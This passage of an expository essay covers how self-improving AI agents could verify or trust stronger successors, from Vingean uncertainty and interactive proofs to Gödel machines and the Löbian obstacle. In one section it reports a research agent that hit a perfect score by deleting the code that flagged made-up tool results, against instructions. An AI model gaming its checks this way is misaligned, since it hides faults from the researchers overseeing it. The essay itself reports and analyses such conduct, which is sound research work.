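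Y can have any of these without the others. A copy of X that has seen the scanner readings has more information, but the same speed and the same axioms of arithmetic. A copy of X on a faster computer can find the millionth digit of π in time, but it will never prove anything that X could not have proved eventually. The difference in speed is still enough to stop X from working out the copy's answers in time. The forum post *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* describes a puzzle in which the first agent cannot predict its successors' answers simply because it has no time to solve all their mathematics questions in advance.

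Replacing PA with ZFC in X's code lets X prove that PA is consistent, but doesn't make it compute π any faster. A stronger theory may not even be better, since PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves more than PA does. A longer program may not be better either. A list of a million coin tosses makes a program very long but is useless unless someone asks about those tosses, whereas a program of only a few lines can produce digits of π for as long as the machine runs.

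A faster mind may not reason better either. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He calls a mind like ours that only runs faster "weakly" superhuman. "Strong" superhumanity would involve more than added speed, though he admits it is hard to say what.

The four premises support some of these senses better than others. X gains information by observing and completes more computation by thinking. Neither strengthens its theory of arithmetic, because storing the theorems X proves doesn't change its axioms. Stored theorems also barely lengthen its program in the relevant sense, since a short program could produce them again, but records of unpredictable observations do lengthen it. So X should expect its later self to have more information and to have done more computation, while a newly built agent could be stronger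 in any of the four senses.

### Predicting a stronger agent

Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, quotes his account of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer would have to be as intelligent as the amplified human to work out exactly what that character would think and do.

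Anyone who could predict every move the chess computer Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue, by making those moves. Its programmers wanted a machine that played better than they did, so they had to give up predicting its moves.

This argument only rules out predicting all of an agent's choices before it makes them. A beginner can often predict a single choice, such as that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken. Given enough years, the programmers could also have worked out any of its moves by following the code by hand. Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. Most adults know the best play in noughts and crosses, so no machine can surprise them with a better move.

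Someone who cannot predict a player's moves may still predict the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you should suspect that it has seen something you missed, and lower your estimate of your chance of winning. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered.

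Your beliefs about Deep Blue therefore go beyond the probabilities you give to its moves. This is possible only because you have not worked out where each move leads. An ideal reasoner in standard probability theory would have done so. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if an agent is logically omniscient, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing the one policy it will follow. For this reason, the report MIRI announced in 2015 argues that the usual expected utility framework fails to reflect the situation of an agent with smarter successors.

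Good's theorem has the same limitation. In the scanner example, X can decide in advance what it will do after each of the two readings. The later X is better informed, but the earlier X could have planned everything it does. With twenty yes-or-no readings, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences to plan for, and a bounded X would have to leave most of the planning to its later self.

X could still learn from experience that improvements tend to help. Benja Fallenstein describes a version of this idea, crediting it to Bill Hibbard, in a January 2015 email in the exchange *self modeling and motivated value selection*. Suppose an agent's average score has risen significantly each time it upgraded its hardware. Even a model far too small to simulate the upgraded agent can learn this pattern and predict a higher score after the next upgrade. This inductive evidence is only as good as the assumption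 that the next upgrade will resemble the earlier ones.

### A program that defies its predictor

The chess argument is informal, but there is a proof that no method can predict every stronger program. Suppose X has a prediction program, P, that reads another program's source code and reports within one second whether that program will open the next box. Y contains a copy of P. When a box arrives, Y runs P on Y's own source code, waits for the prediction, and does the opposite, so P is always wrong about Y. This *diagonal argument* uses the same kind of self-reference as Gödel's sentence.

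To do this, Y needs only a copy of P and slightly more than one second per box. A successor will often have both, because it inherits X's code and runs faster. A stronger agent can therefore still predict a weaker one by running its code. The argument would not apply if P took longer to run than the time Y has.

Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions does not help X much. Y can estimate the probabilities P will report and then do whatever P considers less likely, so P does no better than guessing. Y may have no reason to behave this way, though. The argument shows that P fails for some programs that can run it, but these do not include a Y that always says yes to chocolate.

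In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg turns the diagonal argument into a result about program length. We can write Y's behaviour as a sequence of digits, with 1 for each box it opens and 0 for each it leaves shut. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. Legg says a predictor has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

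His proof has two steps:

1. For any predictor p, build a sequence whose first digit is the opposite of p's first guess, whose second digit is the opposite of p's guess after seeing the first, and so on. The predictor gets every digit wrong. The program that generates this sequence consists of p plus a few instructions to flip its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.
2. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. The sequence that defeats it must then have complexity greater than n. Since that sequence is at most slightly more complex than p, the complexity of p must be at least about n.

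So a predictor that can handle every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Legg also shows that it needs little more complexity than this. A program of length about n can run all the shorter programs side by side and follow one whose output has matched the sequence so far, although this would take enormously long. The lower limit still holds when the measure of complexity includes time or memory, provided that flipping a digit adds little to that measure. An agent with a small program therefore cannot have a reliable method for predicting the output of all larger programs, even with unlimited time.

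The result concerns whole classes of sequences, so a single complex sequence may still be easy to predict. Legg's example is a long random string followed by zeros for ever. Its complexity can be as high as we like, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right from some point on. A successor could be similar. Its program might be vastly longer than X's and its reasons far beyond X's understanding, yet it might always say yes to chocolate, which is all X needs to predict. But X has no general method for telling such successors apart from the rest. It may also be unable to prove that a particular predictor is good enough, because Legg argues that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness results limit what mathematics can establish about predictors.

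### Grading choices one could not have made

If X settles for judging Y's choices after Y has made them, it has to rely on its own judgement, which is worse than Y's in the cases where Y is most useful.

In the earlier example, suppose Y has the scanner but X cannot see the readings. Y opens the half of the boxes with "full" readings and leaves the rest shut. X believes that every box is worth 1 unit to open, so each shut box looks to X like a mistake that loses 1 unit. X therefore estimates that it would average 1 unit per box itself and that Y would average only 0.5, when Y actually averages 3.2.

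X can correct this by counting what Y brings home. Over a few hundred boxes, X will easily notice the difference between 3.2 and 1. But this works only if Y chooses often and X can soon see the results and measure them in units it understands. If Y chooses a plan that takes thirty years, or that cannot be undone if it goes wrong, X gets the evidence too late to use it.

X may also fail to recognise a good answer when it sees one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. The reader does not know the physical laws that the machine relies on, so even a complete description would not show that it cools a room. Demski and Garrabrant draw the general conclusion that if a helper must be "bigger" than the agent it helps in order to be more capable, then the agent is unlikely to be a very good supervisor.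 (The helper has its own difficulty, which is to work out what a less capable agent wants.)

One practical response is to improve the evaluator along with the agent. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a self-improving AI system that does this in phases. The evaluator stays fixed during each phase so the researchers can measure progress. At the end of a phase, a new evaluator may replace it, but only if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. The system then discards the old evaluator's scores. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares this to teaching, where a teacher raises the difficulty only after the student has mastered the current level.

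The researchers report that the system's scientific papers had acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times higher, but a panel of AI agents decided which papers to accept, so the result is better evidence of agreement with other evaluators than of good science. Only the trusted examples in the method do not depend on another evaluator's opinion, and they have to come from questions that someone can already answer. A new evaluator could do well on all of them and still be wrong about harder questions.

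### When checking is easier than finding

People often check answers that they could not have found, so the argument so far may seem too pessimistic. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Similarly, the machine in Weaver's example could check its assistant's proof line by line even if it could not have discovered the proof itself.

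Computer scientists have shown that checking can go much further than this. Suppose two bars of chocolate look identical to X, but Y says they are different kinds. X hides the bars, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Y whether they were swapped. Y can answer correctly every time if the bars differ, but can only guess if they are identical, with less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. So after twenty correct answers, X can be almost certain that the bars differ, even though X still can't see any difference.

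This is a simple *interactive proof*, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier uses random choices so that the prover cannot prepare for the questions. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a very small probability.

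The same idea works for calculations that are far too long for the verifier. Suppose Y claims to know the total of some formula over every way of setting twenty variables to 0 or 1. That is over a million terms, and X has time to calculate only a few. The method is easier to follow with two variables. Let

f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab.

Its four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the true total is 11. Suppose Y claims that it is 12.

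1. X asks Y for the sum over b alone, as a formula in a. The true answer is 2 + 7a. Putting in a = 0 and a = 1 gives 2 and 9, which add up to 11 and would expose the lie, so Y has to send something else. It sends 2 + 8a, which gives 2 and 10.
2. X picks a random value for a, say 5. Y's formula gives 42, while the true one gives 37. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random value will almost always leave Y with another false claim to defend, in this case that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 42.
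3. X asks for f(5, b) as a formula in b. The true answer is 11 + 15b, which gives a total of 37, so Y has to lie again. It sends 11 + 20b.
4. X picks a random value for b, say 3, and calculates f(5, 3) for itself. The answer is 56, but Y's formula gives 71, so X rejects the claim.

With twenty variables, X needs twenty rounds of questions and a single calculation of f at the end. In the full method, all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so X can choose its random values from a finite range. If the prime is over a billion and the formula is as simple as this one in each variable, the probability that X accepts a false total is less than one in fifty million.

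In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the solution takes. These problems include determining who wins many board games under perfect play, if the rules limit how long a game can last. So an X that plays badly could in principle verify Y's claim that a certain move wins, without having found that move or understanding why it works.

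This seriously challenges the view that a weaker agent cannot evaluate a stronger one. But it applies mainly to questions with exact answers, and several of X's questions about Y don't have exact answers.

Y must first be able to work out the exact answer and defend it under questioning. Deep Blue could not have done this for most of its moves. It chose the move that looked best after a limited search, without proof that the move would win. A successor that is much stronger than X but still bounded will make many of its best choices the same way.

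X also has to state the claim precisely. The rules of chess give "this move wins" an exact meaning, but "this plan is good for X" has one only if X can write down how the world works and what it wants, and an agent that doesn't fully understand its own goals cannot write them down. An interactive proof also cannot replace observation. If Y has looked inside a box and X has not, Y can prove what follows from the box being full, but calculation cannot show X that it is full.

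Finally, Y will make a long series of choices, and it may have to make many of them faster than X can ask about them. X could instead ask for a proof about Y's program, such as a proof that Y will say yes to chocolate within a thousand steps for every message of up to twenty characters. That claim covers a large but finite number of cases, and interactive proofs can handle it. But the chocolate game also depends on every later successor in an endless chain. No finite list of cases covers that, so X would need a general proof from axioms it trusts.

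## Trust by proof and the Löbian obstacle (2003 to 2013)

To get a general proof about its successors, X would need a procedure that looks for such proofs and acts on them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed one in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Ten years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in a MIRI paper that an agent requiring proof has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself.

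### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, however poor. The other searches for proofs. The machine can overwrite both.

The proof searcher works from axioms about:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- the reward that each input brings and the cost of each operation
- the environment, even if this is only a range of possible probability distributions
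- ordinary arithmetic, probability and the handling of text
- the initial contents of memory, including the code of both programs
- the utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

These axioms describe the program that contains them, which is possible without circularity because a program can include instructions for printing its own text. The machine can also read part of its memory and treat what it finds there as a theorem, which lets it use observations that do not follow from the axioms alone.

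The searcher produces candidate programs, each with an attempted proof of a *target theorem*:

utility of running the new program now > utility of leaving the old code in place

When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite almost everything in memory. The comparison is more demanding than it looks, because keeping the old code includes continuing to search for other rewrites.

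Suppose the machine has a million steps left and opens one box every 10 steps, gaining 1 unit each time. A rewrite would let it open a box every 5 steps, raising the total from 100,000 units to 200,000, but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find a program at the halfway point that opens a box every 2 steps, then keeping the current program and continuing to search would yield 50,000 + 250,000 = 300,000 units. The target theorem is therefore false for this rewrite. If the rewrite kept the searcher, it would yield 100,000 + 250,000 = 350,000 units, and the target theorem would be true.

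The searcher tries programs that write proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of its time. Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best of these programs would need by itself. The constant can be enormous. If there are ten possible instructions and the best program is 50 instructions long, the constant is around 10⁵⁰.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

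Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem already compares the rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. The machine therefore won't make a small improvement now if waiting for a larger one would be better.

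This optimality is narrower than the name suggests, because the alternatives are only those that this particular searcher would find in the time it has. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that in some environments it can never prove a target theorem.

The theorem assumes that someone can write down the utility function and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency seems too weak an assumption. A machine with a consistent but false axiom about its environment, like X's axiom about red wrappers, could prove a false target theorem and make a harmful rewrite. Ruling this out requires axioms that are sound, at least in what they imply about rewrites.

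### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) think it is impossible in practice to prove most changes to an AI system beneficial. A new testing tool, for instance, might help one coding agent and confuse another. Their system tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

It begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the Python code. Each round has four steps:

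1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

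An agent can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. The line of agents that led to the best performer on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, went through two dips in performance. A machine that accepted only improvements would have abandoned that line.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Progress tapered off when the original agent made all the modifications, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, so at least some of its improvement carried over to a different test.

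A high-scoring agent may still have poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, therefore chooses which agent to build on by combining each agent's test results with those of its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests but its two offspring pass only 4 of 20 each, while agent B passes 8 and its two offspring pass 14 each. A and its offspring have passed 20 of 60 tests and B and its offspring have passed 36, so the system is more likely to build on B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this kind of measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate that value from the tests it has run so far.

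Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also changed how agents decide what to modify. Their agents compare several of their own attempts, or compare an attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task, instead of studying one failure at a time. The paper reports that the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. These figures don't show how much the new method contributed, because the language model differed from the Darwin Gödel Machine's and the starting score was already higher than that system's final score.

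All three systems use coding tests to choose agents that will write code, including their own. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that a poetry test would be a poor measure of an agent's ability to improve its program. They made the procedure for proposing improvements editable too, and it improved in ways that carried over from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics. Their main experiments kept the tests and the method of choosing parents fixed.

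### Limiting the risk of a false improvement

Agents can also pass tests by luck, which becomes more likely as a system tries more changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) controls this risk by fixing its total in advance and dividing it among the tests.

If the total allowed chance of error is 5 per cent, the first test might get 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42. Test k gets 5/(k(k + 1)) per cent, and these shares never add up to more than 5. The chance of making at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each, so the system's chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5 per cent, however many changes it tries. The system must fix each candidate before it draws the data for the final test, and it must use the same measure of utility throughout.

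The team tested this on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration, in 2,000 runs of forty rounds. When changes only had to pass a brief test, 76.5 per cent of runs adopted at least one that was not an improvement. With the full procedure, none did, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate only from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent. An ordinary 5 per cent threshold for each confirmation test, with no overall limit, also produced no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations. The overall limit provides a guarantee, but this experiment did not show that it was needed.

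In a second experiment, the system trained an image classifier. One change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation data, and the system adopted it. The next change had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on the confirmation data, so the system rejected it.

The guarantee also makes later improvements harder to adopt. In one calculation, a test with a 5 per cent threshold had a 29 per cent chance of accepting a small but real improvement. With the stricter threshold for the tenth test, the chance was below 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, a system of this kind will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes.

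### What a graded test leaves unchecked

In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied a fault in their language model, which sometimes wrote out what looked like tool results without having run a tool. To detect this, they had the agent's code add special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was making up results.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The test could no longer detect invented results, but the fault remained. Another agent had partly fixed the fault and scored 1.67, so choosing by score would have picked the wrong agent. The researchers had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they say this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were not hidden.

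Hiding the test makes it harder to game. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. But a hidden test covers only what its designers thought to measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could make each generation of an agent worse in those respects.

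Someone also has to be able to grade the answers, so a high score by Y on tasks X can grade is little evidence of how Y will handle tasks X cannot grade.

The systems also avoid the question of how Y judges Z. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every new agent takes the same tests, whichever agent produced it. No agent can bring another into use on its own judgement, so it doesn't much matter whether that judgement is good. This depends on the agents being unable to change the testing procedure. Wu and colleagues explicitly require that a candidate be unable to alter the evaluator, and that any change to the evaluator be justified separately. The guarantee doesn't cover a successor that operates where it cannot be tested, or one that knows a better way to test.

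Proof could in principle cover such a successor. Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, suggests that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth requiring a system's changes to itself to come with proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a difficulty with what such proofs can establish.

### Löb's theorem

Their argument rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns single instances of the reflection principle:

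If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

Here T can be PA or any theory that extends it and whose axioms a machine can list. There is a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", but does not prove S.
2. Let U be T with the extra axiom "not S". U is consistent, because if adding "not S" led to a contradiction, T could prove S by pointing this out.
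3. U contains "not S" and also proves "if T proves S, then S". It therefore proves "T does not prove S".
4. U can carry out the reasoning in step 2 for itself, and so gets from "T does not prove S" to "U is consistent".
5. U is therefore a consistent theory that proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so T must prove S after all.

Löb's theorem applies to every sentence S, and Gödel's theorem is the special case where S is 0 = 1. Even if T has never proved anything false about a box, it cannot prove "if T proves that the box is full, then the box is full" unless it can already prove that the box is full.

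### An agent that acts only on proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that takes an action only when its theory T proves that the action achieves its goal. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent builds one only when T proves that doing so achieves the goal.

The sealed boxes illustrate this. Box n is full if the nth decimal digit of π is even, and X's goal is that nobody ever opens an empty box. X can open a box, start a successor or do nothing.

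- Opening a box is *safe* if the box is full.
- Starting a program is safe if neither that program nor any later one in the chain ever opens an empty box.

X opens a box or starts a program only after finding a proof in T that doing so is safe. Now suppose X is considering Y, which uses the same theory and the same rule on a faster computer. X might reason as follows:

1. Y opens a box or starts a program only if T proves that this is safe. X can establish this by reading Y's code.
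2. Suppose Y takes one of these actions, a. Then T proves "a is safe".
3. Therefore a is safe.
4. This applies to every such action. So Y opens only full boxes, and starts only programs that never lead to anyone opening an empty one. Starting Y is therefore safe.

X needs this kind of argument because it doesn't specify which boxes Y will open. The problem is step 3. To go from "T proves that a is safe" to "a is safe", X must prove an instance of the reflection principle in T. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T already proves that a is safe. So step 3 works only for actions that T can show to be safe without relying on Y's judgement.

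Box 1 is empty, but X cannot be sure that Y will leave it shut. To be sure, X would have to show that T has no proof that the box is full. That would amount to proving T consistent, which X cannot do in T.

The *Löbian obstacle* is that an agent acting only on proofs cannot prove that a successor using the same theory will act well. X could still approve a Y whose code restricts it to a list of boxes that X has already checked, but then Y's judgement adds nothing.

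### Turning down an exact copy

The obstacle also explains why, in the chocolate game, a program X that accepts only provable winners turns down a copy of itself. A winner is a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only other winners, and X's proofs are in PA. Let R be a program that refuses chocolate, and suppose PA could prove that X is a winner.

Suppose PA could prove that X is a winner. PA can prove that R is not a winner, so it could then prove that X does not accept R. By X's rule, this means that PA has no proof that R is a winner. PA would therefore have proved that there is a statement it cannot prove. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so this amounts to PA proving its own consistency. PA cannot do that if it is consistent, so it cannot prove that X is a winner, and X refuses its own copy.

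Yet X *is* a winner if PA is sound. It accepts chocolate, and every program it accepts is a winner because PA has proved it. The supervisor who uses ZFC could prove this and approve X. But neither copy of X can prove that the other is a winner, even though both are.

*A Simple Model of the Löbstacle*, a forum post, describes the same failure in an endless sequence of agents, all using PA. Each can continue, quit or explode, and chooses by searching for proofs about each action's utility. A sensible sequence would continue forever, but the post shows that some orders of search prevent an agent from trusting the next agent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, likewise find that an agent may be unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites if it treats its future versions as part of its environment.

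The Gödel machine seems to have a related problem. Schmidhuber says it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time it takes. But a faster searcher is useful mainly because it lets the machine find and carry out rewrites sooner. If the axioms could prove false target theorems, a faster searcher might only make a harmful rewrite happen sooner. To rule this out in general, the machine would have to prove that its own axioms are reliable. Schmidhuber can assume the axioms are consistent when he reasons about the machine, but the machine cannot prove their consistency from the axioms themselves.

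The machine may still be able to improve itself. It compares the new version with the old one, and both would act on the same theorems, so some doubts about the axioms may affect both equally. Some cases are also easy. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but is stuck in a long set-up phase. It can prove that it should stop the set-up and press the lever, without having to trust any proofs it might find later.

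### A stronger theory makes approval harder

The obstacle is at least as serious when Y has a stronger theory. Suppose X uses T and Y uses U, which proves everything T proves and more. If X could prove in T that whatever U proves is true, it could reason as follows:

1. Whatever T proves, U also proves.
2. Whatever U proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever T proves is true.

X would have shown in T that T is sound. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every sentence. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that the stronger theory U is sound, because U's soundness implies T's. The supervisor who used PA had this problem with a machine that used ZFC.

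This result is awkward for an agent that expects to grow. An engineer with a weak theory might discover better axioms and want her next machine to use them. If she acts only on proofs from her old axioms, she has to reject that machine, however good the new axioms are.

### Could the agent simply trust itself?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, another forum post, argues that there is no real obstacle, because any agent that uses a logic to make decisions must already believe the logic is sound. Otherwise it would have no reason to act on its proofs. This belief lies outside the logic, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. The agent can then accept a proof from another agent as readily as one of its own.

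This seems right for a proof that X already has. If Y sends X a proof that box 40 is full, X can check it and open the box. But when X decides whether to start Y, the proofs that Y will act on don't exist yet. X has to reason about whatever Y might prove, and to do that it needs T's soundness as a premise.

Adding this premise to T would let X approve a Y that uses T alone, but not a copy of the new X, which uses the premise too. To approve that copy, X would need a premise that also covers reasoning from the premise itself, and by Löb's theorem no consistent theory can include such a premise about itself.

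A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a summary of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, makes another suggestion. X could check only that Y requires a proof in T that an action is safe before taking it, and that Y builds only successors with the same restrictions. X would no longer try to prove that Y's actions will be safe. X can verify these restrictions from Y's code, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

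If T is sound, the rule works, and a designer might reasonably choose it. But X now holds successors to a different standard from its other actions. It won't open a box without a proof that the box is full, yet it starts Y without a proof that Y will open only full boxes. The rule also fixes T permanently, as the comment acknowledges, so no successor can adopt better axioms. The chocolate game's rule of accepting only identical source code had a similar drawback, though the rule here allows the rest of the program to change.

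### A chain of weaker theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider still requiring proof but letting the theory change at each handover. Turing's sequence, in which each theory T(n+1) is T(n) plus the statement that T(n) is consistent, provides what X needs.

Suppose X uses T(10) and is considering a Y that uses T(9). The argument from before now goes through:

1. Y opens a box or starts a program only if T(9) proves that this is safe.
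2. Suppose Y takes one of these actions, a. Then T(9) proves "a is safe".
3. If a were not safe, then at some point someone would open an empty box. A finite calculation could confirm this, and T(9) could reproduce the calculation. T(9) would then prove both that a is safe and that it is not. But T(10) has an axiom that T(9) is consistent. Therefore a is safe.
4. So every such action is safe, and so is starting Y.

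The consistency of T(9) is enough here because a finite calculation can expose any unsafe action. For goals without this property, each theory would have to add the full reflection principle for the one before it.

One proof by X covers the rest of the chain, so X does not need a separate argument about Z. Y will start Z only if T(9) proves that doing so is safe, and "safe" covers everything that Z and its successors do.

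But the chain is finite. Y uses T(9), so it can approve a Z that uses T(8), which can approve a successor that uses T(7). After ten handovers the current program uses T(0), which is PA, and there is no lower theory in the sequence. This last program can still open boxes, but it cannot use the argument to approve another program that uses PA. (It could approve one that uses only a finite part of PA's axioms, because PA can prove each such part consistent. That would make successors weaker still.)

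Starting at a higher level allows a longer chain. An X that uses T(1,000,000) can have a million handovers. One that uses T(ω), which combines all the T(n), can approve a successor at any finite level. But that first successor has to use some particular T(n), so at most n handovers remain. Starting at an even larger ordinal can lengthen the chain, but it still ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

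The theories also get weaker with each successor, whereas a growing agent would expect its successors to get stronger. This makes little difference for the boxes at first, because PA can already prove what any particular digit of π is. But suppose a special box is full if T(5) is consistent. A program that uses T(6) can prove that this box is full and open it. The next program in the chain uses T(5) and, if T(5) is consistent, can never prove that the box is full, however long it searches. A program also can't move back up the sequence, because it would have to approve a successor with a stronger theory.

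### What can still grow

The descent affects only the axioms. In other respects, Y can be far more capable than X.

X's argument does not depend on how fast Y is or how Y finds its proofs. Y could run a million times faster than X and use search methods that X would not understand, as long as Y acted only on proofs in T(9). Y may find in a second a proof that would take X a century, even though X has one more axiom.

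Y can also know more about the world than X. Suppose chocolate is placed in some boxes at random, and a scanner shows a green light only when a box is full. X and Y both have this fact about the scanner as an axiom. Tomorrow Y sees a green light at box 40, concludes that the box is full and opens it. X cannot know about the light in advance, but it can prove in advance that Y will record only lights it has seen, and that whatever T(9) proves from true records is true. This requires the version of the sequence with full reflection principles, because calculation cannot settle what is in the boxes. If the axiom about the scanner is false, X's proof gives no protection.

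X should expect its later self to grow in two ways, by gaining information and by gaining computation, and the chain allows both. It rules out a newly built successor with stronger axioms, and it limits the number of handovers. The last program in the chain may be the fastest and best informed, but it will still have to refuse a copy of itself as its successor.

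## Logical systems that do not force successors to be weaker (2013 to 2024)

The descending chain ends because X starts from a definite theory and each handover uses up one level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains two constructions that let the chain continue indefinitely, and other researchers have since proposed more. All are consistent with Löb's theorem, but each has a drawback because it changes what X has to prove, which goals X can have, or which laws X's reasoning obeys.

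### An unspecified level of trust

In *parametric polymorphism*, one of the two constructions, the agent reasons with a level of trust whose size it never specifies. (Programmers use the same term for code that works with any type of data. Here one proof works for any level of trust.)

A version for the sealed boxes starts from PA and adds a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number. The new theory, Tκ, has an extra axiom for each sentence φ:

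if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ[κ − 1],

where φ[κ − 1] is φ with κ − 1 written in place of κ. X takes an action only if Tκ proves that it is "safe for κ steps". This means that nobody opens an empty box during the κ steps that begin with that action, where a step is one action by whichever program is running. Y has the same theory and the same rule. X can now argue as follows:

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about, so starting Y is safe for κ steps.
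2. Suppose κ > 0, and let a be Y's first action. By Y's code, Tκ proves "a is safe for κ steps".
3. The extra axiom then gives "a is safe for κ − 1 steps".
4. Starting Y takes one step and opens no box. Adding the κ − 1 safe steps that follow makes κ safe steps.

If PA is sound, the theorems of Tκ are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the extra axioms are trivially true, so every theorem is true. When κ is 1, the extra axioms are true as long as every theorem is true for κ = 0, which we have just shown. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on. X's conclusion is therefore correct for every κ, so nobody in the chain opens an empty box.

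That last argument takes place outside Tκ. Inside Tκ, X can prove "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent", but it can never prove that κ > 0. It therefore cannot conclude that Tκ is consistent, so there is no conflict with Gödel's theorem.

Y can be faster and better informed than X, and it uses the same theory, so no logical strength is lost from one agent to the next. But Y cannot have stronger axioms. ZFC can prove the theorems of Tκ true for every κ. If X could use Tκ to prove that the theorems of a Y reasoning in ZFC are true, ZFC could therefore prove its own theorems true, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

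### Counting down from a contradiction nobody has found

The paper's other construction, by Benja Fallenstein, makes trust depend on a statement that nobody has refuted, such as the consistency of ZFC. If ZFC were inconsistent, there would be a first proof of a contradiction, with some code number x. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding such a proof, so x would have to be enormous.

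Here is a simple sequence of theories that works this way. Let U(n) be PA plus the axiom

if x is the code number of the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(x − n) is consistent,

where T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on are the theories in Turing's sequence. X uses U(0), Y uses U(1), Z uses U(2), and so on. To approve Y, X has to show that U(1) is consistent. X cannot tell whether ZFC is consistent, but it can argue from either assumption.

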